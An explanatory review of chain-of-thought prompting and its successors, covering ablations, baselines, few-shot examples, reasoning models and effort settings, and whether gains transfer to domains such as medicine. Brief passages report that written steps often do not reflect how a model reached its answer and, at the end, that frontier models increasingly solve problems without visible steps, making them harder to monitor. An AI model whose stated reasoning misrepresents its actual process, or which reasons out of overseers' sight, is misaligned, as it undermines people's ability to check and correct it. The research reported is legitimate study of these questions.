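# Chain-of-thought prompting and its successors, and whether their gains carry over to specialised domains

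## What step-by-step prompting is and what it is compared with

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to set out intermediate steps before its final answer instead of giving the answer alone. The method became widely known in 2022 through tests on arithmetic word problems and similar puzzles, and researchers have since built more expensive methods on top of it. Whether the gains in those tests were real and whether they carry over to medicine, law, finance or text classification are separate questions, and the answers to both depend on what the researchers compared the method with.

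Suppose a doctor orders 15 mg of a drug per kg of body weight, every 8 hours, for a patient who weighs 70 kg, and the limit for the drug is 3,000 mg a day. Each dose is 15 × 70 = 1,050 mg, an 8-hour interval means three doses a day, and the daily total is 3 × 1,050 = 3,150 mg, which is 150 mg over the limit. A model asked whether the order is within the limit can reply with just "no", or it can write out the three calculations first and then reply.

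### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, describes what people call reasoning in these models as repeated next-token prediction. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks tokens. At zero, it always picks the most probable token; at higher values, it can pick less probable ones, so the same question can produce different texts.

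Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the steps it writes can influence its answer. If *x* is the question, *z* the steps and *y* the answer, a model that writes no steps draws its answer from P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the question. With steps, it first draws *z* from P(z | x) and then *y* from P(y | x, z), the probability of each answer given both the question and the steps. In the dosing problem, once "1,050 mg" and "three doses" are in the text, only a multiplication and a comparison remain. But if the model writes that an 8-hour interval means two doses a day, it will probably go on to write 2,100 mg and wrongly conclude that the order is safe.

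There is also a theoretical reason to expect written steps to help. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the intuition that, without written steps, the network cannot carry out more operations one after another than it has layers, while T written steps raise that number to T. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the network gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but gains clearly new abilities if it grows in proportion to the length. These results rest on standard conjectures in complexity theory, and they concern what a transformer could compute with suitable internal settings, not how much a particular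 model will improve when asked for steps.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, give direct evidence that the values written in a chain affect the answer. They trained a small model to do long multiplication. The version that had to answer at once struggled from three-digit by three-digit problems onward, while the version with steps was close to perfect. They then overwrote single numbers inside the chains. In one case they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model wrote 8493 × 7 = 59,471 instead of the correct 59,451. Such changes did not always affect the result, particularly on easy sub-steps such as multiplying by 1, where the model simply copied the other number. The experiments used one small model on two synthetic tasks, so they show that written values can change an answer, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

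The written steps may not accurately show how the model reached its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared answers with and without the written chain. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) describes transformers that, after suitable training, did better on certain problems with a row of meaningless dots in place of any steps.

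### Prompts, examples and the methods

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey that classifies 58 text-based prompting techniques, defines a prompt as the input that guides a model's output. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt contains a few. For the dosing question, these might be two other orders, each with its verdict. The examples may show only the verdicts or include the calculations as well.

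Researchers use direct answering, in which the model gives only its answer with no written steps, as the baseline for measuring other prompting methods. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compares eight prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions, and for this baseline it asks for only the answer letter. Other studies call the baseline "IO" (for input-output), "answer-only", "no-CoT" or "zero-shot". *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026), for example, uses "Zero-Shot" for a prompt that requests a Python function without asking for any explanation. A prompt that adds "Let's think step by step" but no worked examples is also zero-shot, so a results column labelled "zero-shot" may hold scores for either kind of prompt.

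The methods differ in what they add to direct answering. Zero-shot chain of thought adds an instruction to write steps, and few-shot chain of thought adds examples solved step by step. Self-consistency samples several chains for one question and takes the most frequent final answer. Tree of thoughts adds a search in which the model proposes several possible next steps, rates them, and continues only from the promising ones. In symbolic prompting, the model writes its steps as logic, equations or code, which a separate program can sometimes execute. In tabular prompting, the model writes its steps in a table.

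All of these assume a model that would otherwise answer at once. A reasoning model has learned in training to reason at length before it answers, and it may do so even when the prompt asks for only the answer.

### Test sets and scores

Three benchmarks, or sets of test questions, appear often in this literature. GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems with numerical answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law and medicine to mathematics, with questions drawn largely from exams. GPQA contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard even for capable non-specialists with web access.

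Such tests usually measure accuracy, the share of questions with a correct final answer, regardless of the steps that led to it. In the dosing problem, a model that wrongly counts four doses a day gets 4,200 mg, still correctly answers "no", and scores the same as one that calculated the total correctly.

Accuracy can also mislead when some categories are rare. Suppose that 90 of 100 messages to a clinic are routine and 10 are urgent. A program that labels every message routine is 90% accurate and useless. For this reason studies of text classification often report F1, which combines two shares for each category: precision, the share of the texts placed in the category that belong there, and recall, the share of the texts belonging there that the program found. The formula is

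F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The clinic program has an F1 of 0.95 on routine messages and 0 on urgent ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

How large a gain looks also depends on whether a paper states it in percentage points or relative to the starting score. In one run by Rudyk and colleagues, a small model, Mistral-7B, solved 65 of 195 programming tasks when answering directly and 75 when prompted for steps. That is a rise from 33.3% to 38.5%, or 5.1 percentage points. Their table gives the rise relative to the starting score, which is 15.4%. Both figures are correct and describe the same ten extra tasks, but the relative one looks three times as large, and the gap between them widens as the starting score gets lower.

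### Elicitation, or how good the baseline is

A test score shows what a model did under one prompt, one sampling setting and one scoring rule. Elicitation means choosing the prompt, sampling and tools to bring out what the model can do. Asking for steps and taking a vote over several answers are both forms of elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, estimates that such techniques could improve performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training.

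A poor prompt can understate a model's ability. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 such characters, the best and worst MMLU scores of three small open models differed by 18 to 29 points. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored 79% with "@" as the separator and 33% with a question mark. That range overstates the usual effect, since GPT-4o averaged 69% across all the characters and its score with the question mark was far below most of the others. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) also argues that some of the sensitivity reported in the wider literature may come from scoring programs that miss correct answers in an unexpected form. Still, wording can decide a comparison. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks in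 which paraphrasing the same instruction changed the models' ranking.

A weak baseline makes a new method look better than it is. Suppose that a model scores 60% under a careless direct prompt, 70% under a careful one and 72% when it writes steps. Writing steps adds 12 points over the careless prompt but only 2 over the careful one. Something similar has happened in research on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward rather than changing its prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers in that field and found that most reported scores for the model before training that were well below those in official releases or standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original model did under a proper test.

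How strictly to hold the prompt fixed depends on what is being tested. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a ten-member international network for AI evaluation, recommends constant prompts and settings when testing whether a specific prompt works better. When the aim is to measure what a model can do, a prompt that suits it badly "tells you little about what that model could do if prompted appropriately". The guidance also warns against tuning a prompt so closely to the test that the score overstates the model's ability. A fair test of whether steps help therefore needs the same model, questions and scoring rule for both prompts, and about as much care over the direct prompt as over the new one. Preet and colleagues come close to this. They scored every technique by the same procedure on identical questions, although they did not tune the prompts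 to each model.

Published work often leaves out the details readers need to check any of this. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it explains how that ability was elicited. In their audit of papers that evaluate language models, only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. In the rest, readers can't tell whether a "direct" score came from a model that had reasoned first.

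### Transfer across domains and across models

A gain measured on standard reasoning benchmarks transfers when it also appears in another domain or on another model. In transfer across domains, a prompt helps the same model on a different kind of question. For example, a prompt that raised a model's score on GSM8K also raises its score on questions about contracts or patient records. Transfer across models means that the prompt also helps a different model on the original questions. If researchers apply an old prompt to a new model in a new domain and find no gain, they cannot tell which kind of transfer failed unless they also run the original benchmark on the new model.

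Early results gave reason to doubt the first kind. Lanham and colleagues used one model and one way of asking for steps, and measured a gain of 15 percentage points on algebra problems, a gain of under 4 on MMLU, and a loss of nearly 5 on a test of choosing the right ending for a short text. The average change across these tasks would have been a poor estimate of the change on any one of them.

Rudyk and colleagues provide a small but fairly clean example of the second kind, again with models from before 2025. They ran the same 195 programming tasks three times on two models from the French company Mistral. When the prompt asked for steps, the small Mistral-7B solved 3, 10 and 7 more tasks in the three runs, while the far larger Mistral-Large solved 2, 4 and 3 fewer. Losses of that size are close to what chance could produce, and three runs over the same tasks are not three independent experiments.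 The result is therefore weak evidence that steps harm the larger model, but better evidence that the smaller model's gain did not carry over to it. The AI Security Institute says more generally that current elicitation methods are "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks".

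## Asking for steps, with and without examples

Researchers first got language models to write out steps by training them to. Within about six months, they found that a few worked examples in the prompt, or even one added sentence, could have much the same effect.

### Scratchpads

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) noted that large models could write short programs but often failed to predict what the same programs would output, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. They attributed these failures partly to the fixed number of layers, which limits how much a model can compute before answering directly, so they trained models to write their working in a "scratchpad" first. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, before giving the answer, 86.

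After training on sums of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on sums of nine and ten digits, while models with one improved with size. The scratchpad models had also seen more information during training, which might have explained the difference. To check, Nye and colleagues took a model that had learned to use a scratchpad and trained it further to answer directly. They found no significant benefit, which suggests that the model has to write out the steps when it answers.

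One of their experiments needed no training. They gave a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) four worked examples of evaluating a polynomial, and it evaluated 20.1% of new polynomials correctly, against 8.8% when it had to answer directly. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the scratchpad, a workspace that stores values for later steps to retrieve, from the looser chain of thought, where values appear one after another in the text.

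### Worked examples in the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, dropped the training. They put eight arithmetic word problems, with solutions written out in ordinary English, before each test question. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, subtracts 35 to get 39, and ends with "The answer is 39." The prompt for direct answering used the same eight problems with only the answers, so the two prompts differed only in the written steps.

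They tested five families of models: GPT-3 and its code-writing relative Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. The tests included five sets of arithmetic problems, five sets of commonsense questions and two toy tasks, joining the last letters of names and tracking a coin through a series of flips. The same eight examples served for every arithmetic set except AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, for which they took four from its own training questions. On GSM8K the accuracies were:

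| Model | Parameters | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Codex | not given | 19.7% | 63.1% |

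Small models did slightly worse when asked for steps. They wrote fluent but illogical text and sometimes never reached an answer. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only once models reach around 100 billion parameters, although the 62-billion-parameter PaLM gained 20 points on GSM8K.

That threshold has since disappeared. *Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, scored 3.9% on GSM8K when answering directly and 70.7% with steps. Qwen2.5, with only 1.5 billion, went from 5.7% to 32.5%. In 2022, size was probably a proxy, most likely for the amount and kind of training. Wei and colleagues had warned that size and training are easy to confuse.

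### Why the steps help

Wei and colleagues also tested different explanations for the gain by running ablations, which remove one part of a method to see whether the gain remains. The figures below are for LaMDA with 137 billion parameters on GSM8K, where the model scored 6.5% with direct answering and 14.3% with full steps.

Writing out steps seems to do more than turn a story into an equation that is easier to evaluate. When the model wrote just an equation before its answer, it scored 5.4%. In one problem, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. With only an equation, the model mixed up minutes and points and answered 6; with sentences, it worked out 5 points for the second period and 9 in total. On MAWPS, a set of mostly simpler problems, the equation alone raised accuracy from 43.2% to 50.1%, about half the gain from full steps.

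Another possibility is that any extra tokens help, because the model does more computation before answering. To test this, Wei and colleagues had the model write one dot for each character in the equation, and it scored 6.4%.

The steps might also help the model recall facts it learned in training. If so, they should help whether they come before or after the answer. With the reasoning after the answer, the model scored 6.1%. On joining last letters, it scored zero that way, compared with 77.5% when the reasoning came first. This is the most useful ablation in practice because it shows that the order of steps and answer matters.

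The models in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* needed special training to benefit from meaningless tokens, but some recent models benefit without it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, rose from 54% to about 72% on a simple addition task when 100 to 500 filler tokens came before its answer. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports a smaller rise, from 45% to 51%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on relatively easy competition mathematics. The kind of filler also matters. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers slightly better after Fibonacci numbers, but its accuracy fell to almost nothing after lists of animals or colours. Across the tasks in that paper, filler could beat direct answering but could not match written steps. Extra computation therefore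 seems to explain part of the gain in current models, and the content of the steps seems to explain the rest.

### One sentence in place of the examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, did without examples. Their method calls the model twice:

1. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step." The model continues with its reasoning.
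2. The second prompt repeats all of that text, reasoning included, and adds an opening such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and a program takes the first number it finds, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375.

Worked examples make the second call unnecessary, because the model copies their closing phrase and a program can search for it. With the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, eight examples with full solutions raised GSM8K accuracy from 10.4% to 48.7%. The added sentence alone achieved most of that gain, reaching 40.7%, while eight examples that showed only answers reached 15.6%.

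The exact wording of the prompt affected accuracy. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 opening phrases on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Accuracy was 17.7% with direct answering, 78.7% with "Let's think step by step," 57.5% with "Let's think," and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!"

The phrase that extracts the answer could matter just as much. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that draw on several facts, direct answering scored 12.7% with an extraction phrase fitted to the answer format and 54.3% with the plain "The answer is". Asking for steps scored 54.8% with the fitted phrase and 52.3% with the plain one. Depending on the phrase, asking for steps therefore appeared to raise the score by 42 percentage points or lower it by 2.

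For the dosing question from the previous section (15 mg per kg every 8 hours, a 70 kg patient, a limit of 3,000 mg a day), the prompts could look like this:

| Prompt | What accompanies the question |
|---|---|
| Direct answering, zero-shot | After it: "Reply with only yes or no." |
| Chain of thought, zero-shot | After it: "Let's think step by step." |
| Direct answering, few-shot | Before it: "10 mg per kg every 6 hours, 50 kg patient, limit 2,500 mg a day. Within the limit? The answer is yes." |
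| Chain of thought, few-shot | Before it: "10 mg per kg every 6 hours, 50 kg patient, limit 2,500 mg a day. Within the limit? Each dose is 10 × 50 = 500 mg. Every 6 hours means four doses a day. The total is 4 × 500 = 2,000 mg, which is under 2,500 mg. The answer is yes." |

A real few-shot prompt would hold several such examples, some of them with the answer no.

### Whose examples

In 2022, solved examples worked better than the bare instruction when they fitted the task. Kojima and colleagues also tested mismatched examples by putting solved commonsense questions before mathematics problems. On AQuA, which is multiple-choice like the borrowed examples, the model scored 31.9% with them, slightly below the 33.5% from "Let's think step by step" and well below the 39.0% from suitable examples. On MultiArith, where the answers are numbers, the borrowed examples gave 27.0%, against 78.7% for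 the instruction alone. A ready-made arithmetic prompt could fail in the same way on contracts or patient records. Examples can also worsen the results of newer models that already reason without being asked.

Even when examples fit, results can depend on who writes them. Wei and colleagues had three people write steps for the same questions, and LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K. Three sets of examples drawn at random from the GSM8K training questions gave 12.6% or 12.7%. All of these scores are far above the 6.5% for direct answering, so for arithmetic the method did not depend on one writer's style. Scores varied more on the coin task, where the three writers' prompts reached 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4%, compared with about 50% for direct answering. When the team tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote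 one that solved the task perfectly. A single failed prompt is therefore poor evidence that a task cannot gain from steps.

The model can also write its own examples. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Auto-CoT, which groups similar test questions and takes a typical question from each group. The model solves these when prompted with "Let's think step by step", and its solutions become the examples. Auto-CoT keeps only short questions with solutions of at most five steps, because longer ones are more often wrong. With GPT-3, it scored 47.9% on GSM8K, against 46.9% for Wei's hand-written examples. The one-point difference means little, but the method saves the work of writing examples for each task.

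The clusters keep the examples varied. Choosing the examples most similar to each test question can work worse, because a model that gets one question wrong tends to get similar questions wrong in the same way. Zhang and colleagues collected 128 MultiArith questions that the model had failed with the bare instruction. When given examples with solutions it had written itself, the model still failed 46.9% of these questions if the examples were similar and 25.8% if they were random. Similar examples worked best when people had written the solutions, so the problem was the errors in the model's own solutions. *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023) found that clustering passes over the harder questions, and measured a 2.6% advantage for its own selection method.

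It is less clear how correct the steps in an example must be. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) describes a test in which every example contained deliberately invalid reasoning, and *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) sums up earlier work as finding that invalid examples had little effect. But Zhang and colleagues report a dramatic drop in performance when the steps do not match the question or the answer does not match the steps, although their method held up on MultiArith with half its examples wrong. These findings don't fully agree, but checking a handful of examples takes so little effort that there is no reason to rely on the findings that suggest errors matter little.

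### How long the steps should be, and where the answer goes

Long steps take time and money to generate. In Chain of Draft, Xu and colleagues instruct the model to think step by step but keep each step to five words at most, and they supply examples in that style. For the dosing question, a draft might read "15 × 70 = 1,050; 24 / 8 = 3; 3,150 > 3,000", followed by the answer. With GPT-4o on GSM8K, direct answering scored 53.3%, drafts 91.1% and full steps 95.4%. The drafts averaged 44 tokens and the full steps 205, so drafts used nearly 80% fewer tokens but were about four points less accurate.

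Drafts depend much on the examples. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored 65.5% with drafts, barely above its 61.9% for direct answering, while full steps reached 90.4%. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have seen few such drafts in training and so cannot write them well without examples. The better length can also differ between models. On questions about dates, GPT-4o did better with full steps and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with drafts.

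A prompt should ask for the steps before the answer. If it asks for the answer first, the model draws that answer from the question alone, as in direct answering, and the explanation comes too late to affect it. A form with the answer field above the reasons field has the same effect, which is an easy mistake to make when a program will read the output. A fixed format for the last line also helps. Wei and colleagues ended every example with "The answer is", and Xu and colleagues put four hash marks before the answer so that a program could find it.

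### Splitting the problem first

Chain-of-thought prompting tends to fail when the test question is harder than the examples. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) proposed having the model break the question into simpler ones, then answer these in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. For the dosing order, the model would first list the simpler questions: how large is each dose, how many doses are there in a day, and is the total within the limit?

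Least-to-most prompting did best on SCAN, a test that turns commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On a version where the test sequences are longer than the training sequences, Codex scored 16.2% with a chain of thought and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. But SCAN commands can be split up by fixed rules, and Zhou and colleagues had chosen examples to cover everything the commands can mean. On GSM8K, where finding the right parts is most of the difficulty, the gain was small, from 60.9% to 62.4%. It was larger for problems of five or more steps, from 39.1% to 45.2%, while accuracy on two-step problems fell slightly.

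Zhou and colleagues say that prompts showing a model how to split up problems typically do not carry over between domains. Examples that split up arithmetic problems do not teach a model to split up a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so each new kind of question needs its own examples.

### How written steps go wrong

An early mistake can carry through the rest of a chain. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong GSM8K solutions by LaMDA and judged 46% of them almost right, with a miscalculation, a misplaced number or one missing step. In one of the problems, Jill coaches for 15 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, at $30 an hour. The model multiplied the 15 hours by the 30 dollars, concluded that she coached for 450 hours a year instead of 750, and used the 450 again to work out her salary. A chain that runs straight from question to answer has no built-in step for checking earlier work.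 Kojima and colleagues also saw models reach the right answer, then continue with unnecessary steps and change it to a wrong one.

The model may also choose a label first and then justify it. A prompt such as "classify this message and explain why" encourages this, but it can also happen when the steps come first. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* cites several studies in which answers frequently did not follow from the steps shown, and in Lanham and colleagues' tests on science questions, the chain rarely changed the answer. Wei and colleagues add that wrong reasoning reaches the right answer far more often when there are only a few options. A convincing explanation for a category or a yes-or-no answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps improved the answer.

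Finally, the steps may copy the examples too closely. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that when an example shares much of its wording with the question, models often treat the two as the same problem and copy the example's intermediate steps, or even its conclusion. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found a simple case with GPT-3. The question was how long a chef would need to finish cooking 15 potatoes, at 9 minutes each, with 8 already cooked. The prompt included similar examples that contained the mistake of calculating the time for all the potatoes, and the model did the same and answered 135 minutes. With unrelated examples, it correctly answered 63.

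## Models that already reason without being asked

In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" to a question helped GPT-3 because the model would otherwise have gone straight to an answer. Most current models usually write out the steps of a word problem without being told to. Anyone testing a prompt should therefore first check how the model responds to the question alone.

A study that doesn't test the model on the bare question, with no instruction about how to answer, can show a gain from chain-of-thought prompting where there is none. Suppose a model judges 80% of dosing orders correctly when told to reply with only yes or no, and 90% when told to think step by step. If it also scores 90% on the bare question, asking for steps added nothing, and the yes-or-no instruction lowered the score by ten points.

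### How reasoning moved from the prompt into training

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by instruction tuning, or training it on requests paired with good replies. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that this training data now contains many worked solutions, so the models write such solutions without being asked.

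Not every model reasons reliably without being asked. Pushkin and colleagues asked two small models how much water a mixture would contain if one litre was spilled from 10 litres of orange drink, two-thirds water, and the rest was mixed with 15 litres of pineapple drink, three-fifths water. Mathstral, which Mistral tuned for mathematics, calculated 6 litres of water in the orange drink and 9 in the pineapple drink, then correctly answered 15. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model from Meta, began with "16 liters", reached 15 partway through its explanation, and then went back to 16. Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to show the difference between the models, and Llama writes good solutions to some others.

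*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes reasoning models as having turned reasoning from a prompting problem into a training problem. Usually, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes text like the successful attempts more likely. A smaller model can instead learn by imitating long chains of thought from a stronger one. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, traces the change to OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, which learned to try out strategies and recognise their own mistakes. It also states that every frontier model now reasons.

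When a model already reasons without being asked, it does so whether or not the prompt asks for steps. Comparing the two prompts therefore shows only what the requested steps add to the model's own reasoning.

### What the request still adds

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the GPQA science benchmark. Each model answered each question 25 times under each of three prompts. One prompt included the instruction "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." Another included "Think step by step." The third contained only the question, without the formatting instruction used in the other two.

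Five of the models were not reasoning models. Asking for steps raised the average score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5% and of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7% compared with direct answering. The smallest gain, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. But in most cases the models also wrote a short chain of thought when given only the question, and Meincke and colleagues found that asking for steps had little impact on models that did this. Users could probably have got much of the gain over direct answering by simply asking the question.

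Because Meincke and colleagues repeated each question 25 times, they could also count how many questions each model got right every time. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1% when asked to reason in steps, GPT-4o showed no significant change, and the other three models got worse, with Gemini 1.5 Pro falling by 17.2%. An average can rise while this count falls. Suppose a model answering directly gets an easy question right 25 times out of 25 and a hard one 5 times. With steps, it gets them right 24 and 15 times. Its average rises from 60% to 78%, but it no longer gets any question right every time. The measure is strict, since a model that is right 98% of the time on a question has only about a 60% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row. But for a program that checks drug doses, a new occasional error on easy orders may matter more than a better average.

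Chain-of-thought prompting had very little effect on the three reasoning models' average scores, which rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of questions Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly every time fell by 13.1%. The reasoning models took 20 to 80% longer to reply, which added roughly 10 to 20 seconds. The other models took 35 to 600% longer, but this added only 5 to 15 seconds because they were faster to begin with.

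All eight models are now old, and there is little evidence on how an added request to reason affects newer ones. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) reports that GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini consistently did worse on two sets of programming tasks when the prompt required written reasoning before the code. The paper suggests that this requirement duplicates planning the models already do and gives them more chances to commit to a mistake. This explanation is plausible but untested, because OpenAI does not expose the token-level data that the paper's other analyses needed. Rudyk and colleagues tested older models on programming and found that the trend varied by model family. GPT-4o gained less from structured prompts than GPT-3.5 Turbo had, or did worse with them, while Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still gained substantially from worked examples.

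### When worked examples get in the way

A few-shot prompt asks for steps, but it also gives the model a style to copy and a format for the answer. A model that already has its own way of setting out solutions may do worse when it copies another. Pushkin and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with three models, drawing examples at random from the benchmark's training questions and averaging over ten draws. Their baseline was the question alone, and they did not test direct answering.

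| Model | Bare question | "Let's think step by step" | Best with human-written examples | Best with the model's own solutions as examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points, even at the best of the many settings tried. Examples in the model's own style barely lowered it. With examples that Mathstral had solved itself, without being asked for steps, it scored up to 83.6%. This supports Pushkin and colleagues' explanation, a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples guide a model towards writing steps but also distract it with an unfamiliar style, so they only hinder a model that writes steps anyway.

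The results for the other two models support the argument less well. The paper's text gives Qwen's best score with human-written examples as 83.4%, more than five points below its score on the bare question, but the table includes a score of 87.6%, only one point below. Llama did far better with examples than without, and the step-by-step phrase alone raised its score by 14 points, so a model that tends to answer "16 liters" without showing any reasoning still needs the prompt. Pushkin and colleagues expect the phrase to become useless as models improve, but in their tests it still raised the scores of both Mathstral and Qwen by 2.3 points.

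The scoring rule had a larger effect than any of the prompts. GSM8K solutions end with four hash marks and the answer, and one common scoring program looks for that format. With one example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% under this rule because 96.5% of its replies lacked a valid answer in the expected format. When Pushkin and colleagues asked the model to state just the final number from the same solutions, it scored 86.9%. With 16 examples, it scored 81.1% under the fixed rule and 84.5% when asked for just the final number. The additional examples taught Qwen the format and slightly lowered its accuracy, but the fixed rule alone would make them appear to have taught it to reason.

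Developers still often report few-shot scores for new models, and Pushkin and colleagues argue that this understates the models' ability and makes new methods look better than they are. A new technique that brought Mathstral to 80%, for example, would beat the few-shot baseline by almost six points but score lower than asking the question alone. The argument holds wherever the question alone scores higher than few-shot prompting, but it is unclear how often that happens. The evidence comes from three 2024 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tested on one set of school arithmetic problems, and carefully selected examples might do better than randomly drawn ones.

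### Switching the thinking on and off

Many current models have a setting for how much they reason before replying, usually called thinking or effort. Running the same model with the setting off and on comes closer to the original comparison between steps and no steps than adding a phrase does. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, did this on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. These are the average accuracies for six of their eight models:

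| Model | GPQA, off | GPQA, highest level tested | AIME, off | AIME, highest level tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82.4% | 93.1% | 55.3% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 72.6% | 89.8% | 7.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 64.0% | 90.0% | 25.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.8% | 90.0% | 79.7% | 97.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.7% | 91.9% | 46.0% | 90.7% |
| Inkling | 67.4% | 87.9% | 25.7% | 94.3% |

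These differences are much larger than the few percent that a chain-of-thought request added to o3-mini. A low effort setting often brings most of the gain. At low effort, GPT-5.6-terra reached 89.7% on AIME and GPT-5.6-sol reached 91.0% on GPQA. Claude Sonnet 5 is an exception, as it scored slightly lower on both tests at low effort than with thinking off, though the margins of error overlap.

Turning thinking off does not necessarily make a model answer directly. A program in these tests read only the final answer, so the models could still write out their working in the visible reply. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), which tries to separate the two modes more cleanly, reports that reasoning leaks into the replies of Qwen3-8B, a model with both modes. The replies contained words typical of a model reconsidering its work, and a judge classed the replies as implicit reasoning on all three benchmarks.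 An older Qwen without a thinking mode produced no such words. Frontier models are also becoming able to solve hard problems without visible steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

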